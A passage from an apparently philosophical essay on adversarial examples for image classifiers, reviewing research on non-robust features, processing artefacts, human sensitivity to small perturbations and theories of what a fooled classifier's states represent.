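At the smallest budget, most successful attacks are bugs or close to it, and at 8/255 hardly any are. Nakkiran's attack still found bugs at 8/255, succeeding on 98.6% of pictures without using features that other networks share. Ordinary attacks follow the gradient, which tends to lead them to features that the copies share when the budget is larger. The percentages for ordinary attacks therefore show which weaknesses those attacks find, not all the weaknesses a network has.

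Two further results suggest that bugs and useful non-robust features are different things, not just the ends of an arbitrary scale. For the first, the paper tested the stability of adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255 by applying the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Examples from the ordinary attack kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples from Nakkiran's attack kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the original picture's label.

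The other result comes from a different training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low even when its parameters shift slightly. At a budget of 1/255, this method reduced the share of successful attacks with JSΔ below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest change that could alter the features shared with the copies stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value, compared with 0.051 for a robustly trained network. So a training method can remove many of the bugs without making the useful features less fragile.

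The paper acknowledges that real cases probably lie on a continuum. The copies share the attacked network's design, training method and training pictures, so their agreement shows only that a feature is not an accident of one training run. A quirk that every network of this design picks up would score just as high. The measure therefore does not fully justify calling high-scoring features "data features", as the paper does.

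### Whether the second network only copies the first

In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, the network that guided the alterations had been trained on correctly labelled photographs, so the altered pictures could have passed on what it had learned to the second network. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that this is a form of distillation (training one network on the outputs of another) and that distillation does not require the alterations.

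To show this, Wallace stopped training a ResNet-18 early, at 63.1% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and used it to label all 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures that it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. He also trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used it to label photographs of clothes as digits, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes with these labels classified 91.04% of handwritten digits correctly.

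Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network cannot simply be copying the first one's parameters, because their experiments also worked between different architectures. The second network must therefore be learning features from the first, as they had claimed. For example, a half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on the mislabelled horse would learn the same association, which would help it classify real frogs.

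Nakkiran's images are the strongest evidence for this reply. They also carry labels that a trained network assigns to them, so if such labels were enough to pass on what the network has learned, a new network trained on these images should have learned to classify natural ones, but it did not. Leakage therefore cannot explain the difference between Nakkiran's images and those of an ordinary attack, whereas the presence or absence of useful features can.

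In another example, Wallace gave random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a small network to fit them all, and made adversarial examples for it. A second network, trained only on those examples with their wrong labels, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Because the original labels were random, neither network could have learned a general pattern. The result is a weaker challenge to Ilyas and colleagues than it first appears, because Wallace tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised. Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on new photographs, where memorised labels would not help.

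Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from pictures that look mislabelled to us by using only features we can see, such as a green background. The case for features that people miss therefore has to rest on the size of the alterations and on the controls in the deterministic experiment.

### What the features might consist of

None of this shows what a useful non-robust feature looks like. Goh looked for examples in a simple setting, where a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values and the task is to tell trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The robust usefulness of such a feature equals its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty, which is the perturbation budget times a number that depends on the weights. Goh calculated both quantities for the main directions in which the pictures vary. The directions that capture fine detail were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction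 was clearly both useful and non-robust.

Goh could construct such features by combining directions in two ways. The first, which he calls an ensemble, adds up many fragile features that are each nearly useless and not too closely correlated. The average of the weak features in the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is an example. Goh describes the ingredients as "non-useful", but each must be slightly useful, since features with no usefulness would add up to none. The second, a containment, mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. For example, the robust feature might have a usefulness of 0.8 and lose 0.2 under attack, while the fragile one has a usefulness of 0 and loses 2. If the two are uncorrelated and an attacker can shift both fully at once, an equal mixture, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.57 before the attack and −0.99 after it.

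The deterministic experiment rules out containments as an explanation of its result, which leaves ensembles or something like them. This matters for whether the features are real, because computing a weighted sum of pixels doesn't require a deep network. If the sum predicts "truck" on new photographs, the correlation is in the photographs.

The fine patterns could still be related to visible ones in different ways. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish three types of feature:

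- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people can interpret, such as the shape of a dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small patterns that mean little by themselves but are entangled with a Type A pattern. The texture of a dog's nose might be an example.
- Type C features are non-robust and respond to predictive quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible object.

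If all non-robust features were Type C, a network that relied on them would fail to classify pictures in which only robust features predicted the label. Following Ilyas and colleagues, Springer and colleagues trained networks on altered pictures, then tested them on robustified pictures from CIFAR-10 and from a small, nine-class version of ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random new labels scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on these pictures, where guessing would score 10%. However, robust features that leak into the random-label pictures can produce about 23.5% accuracy without any entanglement, so leakage alone could explain these scores. The network trained with deterministic labels is a better test because it avoids this problem. It scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, barely above guessing. On the nine-class dataset it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, compared with 11.1%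 for guessing if the classes are equally common. So there is some evidence for Type B features, and it is much clearer on the nine-class dataset than on CIFAR-10.

The test also assumes that the robustified pictures contain no useful non-robust features, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* gives reason to doubt. A network trained in the ordinary way on robustified pictures had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for robust training. At 8/255, over 90% of the successful attacks on it had a JSΔ of at least 0.10, so they mostly used features that its copies shared. The network had apparently learned non-robust features again from the robustified pictures. The paper takes this to support entanglement, meaning that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones and cannot be put into a picture without them. However,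 an imperfect filter would produce similar results. Neither study identifies a specific visible feature, such as a nose or whisker, that a network responds to.

### Usefulness under other training objectives

If non-robust features are informative about what a picture shows, they should also be useful to a network that learns in another way. Li and colleagues tested this with robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet, which they built using ordinary and robust classifiers, following Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on each version with four objectives, of which one was ordinary training with labels and the other three use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar outputs to two altered copies of the same picture; in masked image modelling, it fills in hidden parts; and in diffusion, it removes noise.

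To compare the networks, Li and colleagues froze each one's learned features, added a linear classifier on top, and measured accuracy on natural test pictures. They divided this by the accuracy the same objective reaches with natural training pictures. The lowest of the four ratios is their score for how useful the features are across objectives.

| | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
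| CIFAR-10, worst objective | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, worst objective | 0.672 | 0.134 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, training with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |

Attacks showed the same division by training objective. Adversarial examples for one network trained with labels usually fooled others trained with labels, even if their architectures differed, but rarely fooled networks trained with another objective, even if the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that belong to one way of training, like a meaningless mark added to every picture of a class. They also doubt that the robust features are really robust. Under a stronger attack with a budget of 4/255, networks trained on robustified pictures with the least favourable objective had a robust accuracy of only 0.23%. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the data is not the only source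 of the vulnerability.

These results show that non-robust features are much less versatile than robust ones, but they are weaker evidence that the features are not real. A mark on every picture of a class is really there, even if it doesn't help a network fill in a hidden corner. The design also puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. Each non-robust picture is a randomly chosen photograph with a slight alteration, so nearly everything in it is unrelated to its label. A network trained to fill in hidden parts can get most of the picture right while ignoring the alteration, which leaves the linear classifier with only the irrelevant content to work with. Scores would be low even if the alteration contained a real pattern, because this objective gives the network no reason to learn it.

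### Processing artefacts

The explanations so far treat non-robust features as either real patterns in the pictures or accidents of one network. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has missed a third category, the processing artefact. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises when a processing method interacts with its input. Unlike noise, it can be a reliable guide to something in the world, but it is not a feature of the thing being studied.

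The Doppler effect is a familiar case. If a train travels at 30 metres per second and its horn sounds at 400 hertz, someone beside the track hears about 439 hertz as the train approaches and about 368 once it has passed. The horn's note stays the same, though a naive listener might conclude that it changes. The train's motion causes the shift, so someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. Weather radar uses the same effect to measure the speed of rain.

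The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what a network does, because it comes from a calculation. A signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1 can be approximated by adding up smooth waves:

S(x) = (4/π) · (sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …).

The sum overshoots the signal near the jump. With 5 waves, it peaks at about 1.18, 0.31 from the jump, although the signal never exceeds 1. With 125 waves, the peak is still about 1.18 but only 0.013 from the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without lowering it. The overshoot is therefore a reliable sign of a nearby jump, but not an accurate measure of the signal's height.

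Buckner thinks that the last layers of a deep network could well contain useful artefacts of this sort. Early image-generating networks, for example, left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Engineers learned to reduce these patterns after tracing them to the size of the steps in which a network assembles a picture. Buckner also gives an example from human vision. When he cycled through one forest in Germany, the flickering sunlight used to bring on the jagged shimmer that some people see with a migraine. This happened to him nowhere else in the country, so the shimmer perfectly indicated that forest even though it was not part of it.

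He does not conclude that non-robust features are artefacts. People's failure to see a pattern doesn't show that processing created it, and other animals see things that we do not. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on what it is used for. A doctor may use the Gibbs overshoot to tell when a heart signal jumps, but using its height to set the voltage of a pacemaker would be dangerous.

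This dependence makes it less clear whether non-robust features lie in the data or in the processing. Every feature a network computes is a function of the picture, and if it predicts the label on new pictures, that correlation is a fact about the pictures. The overshoot is likewise a fact about the signal, in that anyone who adds up the same waves will get it. It becomes an artefact when someone reads it as the signal's height. Anyone who calls a non-robust feature an artefact therefore needs to say what the network or its user uses the feature as evidence of.

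### Grue and natural similarity

A feature that works on every picture examined so far may still fail on the next one. Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which "grue" means green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two make different predictions about emeralds after t. We can't reject grue as an artificial combination of green and blue, because if we start with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t, green after it), green becomes the combination, grue before t and bleen after. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices.

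W. V. Quine offered an evolutionary explanation for the entrenchment. Our ancestors survived partly because their evolved sense of similarity picked out features worth tracking, which gives us some reason to trust "green" over "grue". Features outside that sense may still be useful, and Quine himself expected mature sciences to leave it behind. On Buckner's reading, non-robust features are ones that our evolved sense of similarity does not pick out. If they allow better predictions, a follower of Quine has no principled reason to reject them, although explanations that use them might never give people a feeling of understanding.

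The parallel with grue is closer than Buckner presents it. Nakkiran points out in a footnote that every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all natural data. Such a twin can have the feature's value on natural pictures and the opposite value on all others. An altered picture is not natural, so an attack reverses the twin's value. Nakkiran concludes that the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues is empty, since every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. The objection works against the definition, but less well against the experiments, which show that networks learn some fragile features, not just that such features can be defined.

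The deterministic experiment also has the shape of Goodman's puzzle. Every altered picture fits both the rule "give the label that the fine pattern indicates" and the rule "give the label that comes after the visible object's on the list". The two rules give different labels only for natural pictures, which the new network has not yet seen. Which rule it mostly follows on those depends on what networks learn easily as well as on the altered pictures. Networks trained on the altered pictures of Ilyas and colleagues mostly followed the fine-pattern rule, while those trained on pictures from Nakkiran's attack almost always followed the visible-object rule.

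### Three divisions and a test

Buckner proposes sorting the features that networks learn in three steps. The first separates predictive features from non-predictive ones, which machine learning already does by testing networks on new data. The second separates the predictive features that people can understand from those they cannot. The third divides these inscrutable features into artefacts and inherent patterns in the data.

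He treats the middle division as the one between robust and non-robust features, but a non-robust feature isn't necessarily inscrutable. Springer and colleagues suspect that such a feature may be part of something visible, such as a dog's nose.

Buckner uses Goh's examples to start on the last division, but he reports one of them wrongly. He says that an ensemble combines fragile and useless features into one that is useful and robust, whereas Goh says the result is useful and non-robust. Goh's construction would make little sense otherwise, since he was looking for useful non-robust features. The error matters because Buckner suggests that a mature science might want to keep ensembles. This would be an easy decision if they were robust, but since they are not, it depends on whether anything in the intended use is likely to disturb them. Buckner's view of containments holds up better. One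 can always replace a containment with its robust part, which predicts the label at least as well, so there is little reason to keep it. But a containment is more like grue than like a lens flare, because it does not depend on how a lens or a network works.

Buckner recommends triangulation, which he takes from sociology, to tell artefacts from inherent patterns. Researchers who don't fully trust any single method study the same question with several, and have more confidence in an answer that keeps coming up. For networks, this means varying the design and training to see which features persist. He notes that nobody yet knows which settings produce which features, so it is unclear what to vary.

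The later experiments were not run as a single test of this kind, but they cover much of it. Many non-robust features persist when only the random start changes, as the 2026 measure shows. Many also persist across architectures, since attacks transfer between them. They mostly do not persist when the training objective changes. Springer and colleagues also report that networks share slightly robust features more than very fragile ones. An ordinary network scored 58.3% on test pictures rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, and 79.9% on pictures rebuilt from the features of a network trained to be robust to very small changes.

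Agreement between random starts or architectures is weak evidence that a feature lies in the data, because the methods are so alike that they could share the same bias. The networks in these experiments are mostly convolutional, meaning they scan a picture with small filters, and they all learn by following gradients, often on the same small photographs. Changing the objective is a more independent check, and non-robust features do badly on it. But that result is weak evidence against a pattern if the new objective gives a network no reason to learn it. Goh's weighted sums come from a very different method and show that useful, fragile features can exist without a deep network, but nobody has shown that deep networks use the same features.

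Buckner also suggests asking what happens when someone intervenes on the feature. Medicine that stops the migraine shimmer leaves the forest unchanged, which confirms that the shimmer was never part of the forest. For classifiers, the corresponding experiment would be to change something about real dogs, cameras or backgrounds and check whether the fine pattern in the photographs changes too. The experiments on non-robust features all intervene on pixels or on training, so they can show that a pattern is in the photographs but not how it got there.

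### What each answer implies for content

Suppose a network's "dog" state responds to a fine pattern that really is in the photographs. The pattern is then a candidate for what the state represents, because the state can be accurate or inaccurate about it. But the pattern need not be a property of dogs. It could come from their fur, or from the lenses and backgrounds that people tend to use when photographing them. The pattern's presence in the photographs therefore allows the state to represent something, but is not enough to make it represent dogs.

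If the pattern is an artefact, it is less plausible that the network represents it, because nothing in the scene matches it. The pattern might still help the network represent something else. A listener who judges a train's speed from the Doppler shift has a belief about the train, not about the shift. Similarly, an artefact that reliably accompanies dogs could be part of how a state represents dogs, provided that something else makes the state about dogs.

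A bug cannot be represented even in this indirect way, since it has no steady connection with anything in natural pictures. When Nakkiran's attack makes a network call a dog an airplane, the picture contains no airplane pattern for the network's "airplane" state to correctly represent. If that state has any content, the content must come from occasions when the state responds to something else, and calling the altered dog an airplane then looks like an ordinary error. A fooled network can be said to have correctly detected another pattern only when the attack adds a useful feature.

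## Whether people can see what the network responds to

The argument from imperceptible features assumes that people cannot perceive the features a small perturbation alters. This could mean that people do not notice the alteration, that it does not influence their judgements, or that they could not learn to use it even with practice. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a change that nobody notices may still influence a decision, and a visible pattern may have no influence because people have never had a reason to attend to it.

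Whether people notice the change to an image depends largely on the perturbation budget. An ordinary screen could not display the change to the panda photograph. Larger budgets leave a visible texture, but people may find no meaning in it. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, people cannot recognise any meaningful structure in the panda perturbation even when it is magnified enough to be visible.

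### Brief glimpses

If an adversarial example is defined as one that leaves people's judgement unchanged, no experiment could find one that changes it. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by using the judgement of people who can look for as long as they like as the standard. They then test whether the same pictures mislead people who see them only briefly.

The researchers computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the edges of the picture roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its range, a limit they chose so that the perturbation would be noticeable. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of black-and-white noise patterns, and pressed a button for one of two classes, such as cat or dog. As a control, some pictures carried the same perturbation turned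 upside down, which kept the amount of texture the same but stopped it from lining up with the picture. The flipped perturbation changed the classifications of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

People made more mistakes with the real attack than with the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same data and puts the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the real attack than with the control.

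The perturbation may have caused some of these mistakes by covering up part of the animal. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, people still misjudged 13.5% of the attacked cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the controls. But Elsayed and colleagues also included pictures for which both answers were wrong. They might alter an airplane towards "dog", for example, and offer only "cat" and "dog". Covering up parts of an airplane gives no reason to prefer "dog", yet people chose the attacker's class more than half the time. So the perturbations carried some information about that class that people could use. The effect was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

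### Guessing the machine's label

Some of the evidence that people can make sense of adversarial images comes from "rubbish" or "fooling" images, which a network confidently labels as familiar objects although people see no such objects in them. These are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they do not start from photographs that people can already classify. Their patterns are often easy to see. For example, one image that a network labels "baseball" contains red hatched lines that resemble stitching.

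Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labelled each picture. They ran eight experiments, seven with about 200 people and one with about 400. Five of the experiments used rubbish images and three used altered pictures of real things. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, later calculated how often, on average, people agreed with the machine.

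| Pictures | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish patterns | Machine's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Rubbish patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| Rubbish patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Rubbish resembling television static | 8 images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
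| Photographs with an altered patch | 2 labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered texture | 2 labels | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who beat chance, which was 88% in the experiment with 48 labels. A person guessing at random among 48 labels agrees with the machine on one picture in 48, on average. They counted everyone who agreed on two or more pictures, and half of those who agreed on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues point out that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as beating chance by this method. Across two versions of the experiment, none of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the machine on half or more of the pictures. The 88% is good evidence that some agreement exists, but the 10.1% is a better measure of how much.

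Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, all with rubbish images. In one, 200 people saw ten of the original images and chose among four labels for each, so chance was 25%. One of the four was the network's label, which it had picked from 1,000 with over 99% confidence. People chose that label 49.8% of the time when the other three were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the other three were things that share the image's visible feature. For example, one image has a bright orange curve and the network labels it a volcano. The alternatives that share this feature were a table lamp, a lighter and a missile.

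Agreement also depended on which image represented a category. People did much better than chance with the most recognisable image for each label and worse than chance with the least recognisable, although the networks were equally confident about both. With new static-like images, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image. Choosing images that many networks label alike did little to raise people's agreement with the networks. In one such set, two randomly chosen networks agreed on more than 90% of labels, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10% when the alternatives were competitive.

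Using the most tempting wrong labels makes the test harder than most choices people face, perhaps unfairly, but it shows how they chose in the easier version. They saw the orange curve and used it to rule out labels that did not fit, but they did not take it as a sign of a volcano in particular.

These results don't show whether people can see what the network responds to in ordinary photographs with small changes. The changes were also visible in the pictures in the last three rows of the table. Some digits had 14% of their pixels altered, and the patches on photographs sometimes looked like miniature versions of the object the machine named. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture, even in a forced choice.

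### Choosing between nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues tested small changes, altering each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph, side by side and without a time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions might show an omelette, so people could not answer just by recognizing the object. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants, recruited online.

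| The two versions | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% | Possible confound |
|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to be more or less cat-like for the networks | 3 to 5 points | One may simply look sharper |
| Another object altered towards "cat", or with that perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points | One may look more distorted |
| Another object altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | The question is odd |

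The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four budgets. The bias grew with the budget. The last design is the most informative because people saw the same pair of pictures under two questions, and their choices changed with the question. If they had simply preferred the sharper or more distorted picture, they would have chosen it both times. A further control in the second design showed that the attacked pictures looked more distorted, but that this did not explain people's choices.

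Even perturbations limited to 2/255 had a reliable effect on people's choices. In the last design, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time at that limit, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A network that was not used to create the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time.

An effect this small is detectable only because participants made so many choices. Each person made 96, apart from a few attention checks. If the four budgets were equally common, the 389 participants made about 9,300 choices at the smallest budget. In that many fair coin tosses, the share of heads would rarely be more than one percentage point from 50%.

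### Why forced choices reveal more than naming

When people name a picture of an omelette, strong evidence for "omelette" outweighs weak evidence for "cat". A forced choice between two versions of the picture avoids this problem because the evidence for "omelette" is nearly the same in both.

A simple model illustrates the difference. Suppose that each picture gives a person some evidence for "cat", which varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and that altering a picture raises the average by 0.07. If people say "cat" only when the evidence is at least 4 above the usual average, the alteration raises the rate from about 3 to about 4 in 100,000. No realistic naming experiment would detect that. But if people compare an altered picture with an unaltered one and must pick the one with more evidence for "cat", they pick the altered one 52% of the time. In the same model, the network's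 85.3% requires a shift of about 1.5, which is about twenty times as large.

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, use sound to make the general case for such sensitive tests. They studied audio commands that a speech-recognition program can transcribe but that people had reportedly heard as meaningless noise. In earlier tests, nobody could write down the words. In their five experiments, with 100 people each, participants could distinguish the commands from closely matched non-speech, finish familiar phrases, and solve simple sums posed in the distorted speech. They compare these participants with patients who have damage to the visual cortex, some of whom cannot say how a line is oriented but answer correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical.

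The comparison with speech is limited. The audio clips were distorted versions of real sentences, so they contained something for people to understand, whereas an image of an omelette altered to make the network label it "cat" never contained a cat.

### Why a bias is not the same as seeing a cat

Choosing the "more cat-like" omelette does not mean that a person sees a cat in it. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) say in their plain-language account of the experiments, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that neither picture looks anything like a cat and that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary. People also made relatively few mistakes when classifying a single altered picture, even at 16/255. The alteration changes the network's classification, but people still see an omelette and lean only very slightly towards one picture when asked which is more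 cat-like.

The bias also doesn't show which features people were using. Small perturbations mainly exploit non-robust features, but Goh's experiment on leakage showed that they can also push robust features slightly towards the new class. A faint curve that suggests an ear could be enough to produce a bias of two percentage points. In that case, people would be responding to a weak version of a feature they ordinarily see, while the network responded mostly to non-robust features.

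The way Veerabadran and colleagues made their pictures makes this more likely. Their perturbations had to fool six networks at once and keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted, and these requirements can produce more meaningful shapes. Elsayed and colleagues describe an earlier attack that made a network classify a cat as a computer from many angles, and the altered cat gained parts that look to people like a computer. An attack that fools several networks is also unlikely to depend on bugs of the kind Nakkiran found. The human results therefore come from a favourable sample of adversarial examples and may not hold for all of them.

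Another experiment suggests that people respond to visible structure in the perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks with those from networks that use self-attention, a method that can relate distant parts of a picture directly. People clearly preferred the self-attention versions as examples of the target class. Those versions contained more edges, and people's choices were weakly correlated with the difference in edges (0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Perturbations computed on robustly trained networks can change what people see even more, but those networks rely on different features.

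### Performance and competence

If people cannot see a perturbation, the reason may have little to do with how they recognise objects. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes a system's competence, which is what it knows or can do in principle, from its performance, which is what it does in a given situation. For example, babies drop their toys as if they expected nothing to happen, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They seem to know something about falling but control their hands too poorly to show it.

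Firestone applies this to adversarial examples. A network receives the exact pixel values, while a person sees the image on a screen, and both the screen and the eyes lose detail. If the detail never reaches the brain, people's failure to respond to it doesn't show how the brain would have used it. For a fair comparison, researchers might blur the network's input or give the network and the person the same choice of labels.

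If people can't see a feature only because their eyesight is too weak, that is a poor reason to think that they and the network represent different things. Someone who takes off their glasses can no longer see a dog's whiskers but may still see a dog.

The distinction can also confirm that a difference between people and networks is deep. Firestone describes a study of nine convolutional networks that had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All performed at or near chance. On one problem, the best network failed after a million training examples, whereas people needed only six examples to learn the task. Neither poor eyesight nor an unfair choice of labels explains the network's failure.

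Dujmović and colleagues doubt that the limits of human eyesight explain most of the difference between how people and networks respond to adversarial images. The same method produces some rubbish images that people can interpret and others that they cannot, and there is no reason to think that only the second group depends on invisible detail. Networks also fail when someone changes the colours of a picture or photographs an object from an odd angle, although people can easily see these changes. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that networks often rely on features that people can see but ignore.

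Their examples are convincing for visible changes, but they do not include small perturbations of photographs, for which the evidence on eyesight is mixed. The panda perturbation cannot be seen on an ordinary screen, so the limits of screens and eyes clearly explain why people do not respond to it. At 2/255, however, a perturbation affects people's choices, so some information about it must reach the brain. Firestone cites the blurring layer as a case where a human limitation made a network's errors more human, but Veerabadran and colleagues later found no reliably strong increase in the human bias from adding it. Limits of the eye are therefore at most part of the explanation, and people seem to give very little weight to some information that does reach the brain.

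People's robustness may also depend on how long they look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that, given more time, feedback connections in the brain may correct a first impression. They also allow that people could be just as vulnerable to attacks designed for brains, which nobody can compute the way they compute attacks on networks. Human vision may therefore have a comparable weakness even when a network's adversarial examples don't fool people.

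### Looking like a bagel and looking to be a bagel

A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Zhou and Firestone suggest that many odd classifications reflect this difference. People can say that a round golden blob looks more like a bagel than a baseball, but nobody would take it for a bagel. On this proposal, the label "bagel" describes what the blob looks like, but the classifier has to return a label from its list and has no output for saying that the blob doesn't appear to be a bagel.

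This proposal fits some rubbish images well. It also explains why a network can label a blob "bagel" with high confidence without having mistaken it for one, since the confidence only reflects how "bagel" compares with the other labels. But the orange curve is a problem for it. If the network's label captured how the picture looks to people, they should also have preferred "volcano" to "table lamp" and "missile". People and networks seem to disagree about what a picture resembles as well as what it shows.

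The proposal does even less to explain small perturbations. A photograph of an omelette altered by 2/255 neither resembles a cat nor appears to be one. A restricted list of labels cannot be the whole explanation either, because small perturbations also fool multimodal models, which can say that a photograph vaguely resembles another scene. A classifier's choice of label alone cannot show whether it has the competence to distinguish internally between something that resembles a bagel and an actual bagel.

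### Whether people could learn to use the features

There is little evidence on whether people can learn to see what the network responds to. In the experiment with static-like images, Zhou and Firestone found that people matched labels to images better in later trials than in earlier ones. The experiment had only eight trials, and the images have small patterns near the centre that people may notice on close inspection. The improvement suggests that people can get used to strange pictures, but it is weak evidence that they can learn to see small changes to photographs.

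Networks learn their features from at least tens of thousands of labelled pictures. A fair test of people would need to show them many altered photographs, give feedback after each answer, and then use new photographs to check what they had learned. Practice would not help with a change that the screen does not display, but it might strengthen the slight sensitivity that people's choices already show to changes of 2/255 or more.

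### How much of the premise survives

The strong premise that people cannot perceive the features has not been established. It holds for changes that a screen cannot show, though which changes those are depends on the display. For somewhat larger changes, the experiments support a weaker premise, that people do not recognise what the perturbation adds as a sign of the new category and that it has very little influence on their judgements.

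This makes the argument about content harder to complete. If the features a state responds to determine its content, then even a slight human response to a perturbation would contribute to the content of a human percept. The person and the network would differ in how much weight they give to the features, and the argument would need an account of how much weight is enough to change what a state represents. If people respond only to the faint robust part of the perturbation, the contrast with networks is sharper, but the human experiments do not separate that part from the rest.

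## What theories of content say a fooled classifier represents

People and networks give very different weight to the pattern that a small perturbation adds to a photograph. Whether they therefore represent different things depends on what fixes the content of a state. Philosophers have proposed several answers, and one case is enough to compare them. Engineers train a classifier in the ordinary way on labelled photographs and freeze its parameters. An attacker then slightly alters a photograph of a cat, and the classifier goes into its "dog" state, the activations that lead to the output "dog". Suppose the attack adds a useful non-robust feature, the "dog pattern", which is a fine pattern that most photographs of dogs contain and most photographs of cats lack.

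The classifier has misrepresented the cat if the state means "dog", but it has made no mistake if the state means "dog or altered cat" or "the dog pattern is present". Philosophers developed most theories of content for people and animals, so applying the theories to a classifier usually goes beyond what those philosophers claimed.

### The disjunction problem and the frog

Under the simple causal theory, on which Joan's belief about the fox was true, a state represents whatever causes it. The dog state therefore represents "dog or altered cat", even though that content looks contrived. Philosophers follow Jerry Fodor in calling this the disjunction problem. To solve it, a theory has to explain why the content includes dogs but not altered cats, without assuming from the start that classifying altered cats as dogs is a mistake.

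The usual test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing. In a pond these are often flies, but the frog also snaps at pellets. The signal in its brain could mean "fly", "frog food" or "small, dark, moving thing". When the frog snaps at a pellet, the signal is inaccurate on the first two readings and accurate on the third.

Evolution doesn't obviously settle whether the frog's detector represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If the two always occur together, a detector that helps the frog catch one helps it equally to catch the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty that remains even if they sometimes occur apart. The detector helped the frog's ancestors because responding to small, dark, moving things led them to catch those things, which gave them food. Each step contributed to the detector's survival, so each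 could be what the detector is for.

The classifier is in a similar position, with the dog pattern in place of the small, dark, moving thing. Dogs and the dog pattern mostly occur together in its training pictures, which are the only environment it has had. Its state could also mean "picture that people label 'dog'", a candidate content that the frog lacks, because people supplied the classifier's labels.

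### Dretske's learning period

In his early work, Fred Dretske held that a state N indicates a condition F only if F is certain given N:

P(F | N) = 1.

On the simplest version of his theory, a state represents whatever it perfectly indicated while the animal was learning. Once learning has fixed the content, something else can trigger the state and produce an error.

Dretske's theory seems to suit image classifiers, although he did not write about them. Networks often fit their training pictures almost perfectly. If, by the end of training, only pictures of dogs produce the dog state, then the probability of a dog given that state is 1, and if an altered picture of a cat produces it later, that is an error. One of the usual objections to the theory, which Buckner (2022) raises in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, is that people go on improving their concepts for decades, so there is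 no natural moment when learning ends and mistakes become possible. A frozen classifier avoids this objection because its learning ends when the engineers stop training it.

His other objection applies to classifiers too. Perfect correlation is rare during learning, since learners make mistakes and their surroundings are noisy. A network starts out guessing, and some of its training pictures may carry the wrong label. One could count only the last pass through the pictures, but someone would have to justify that choice.

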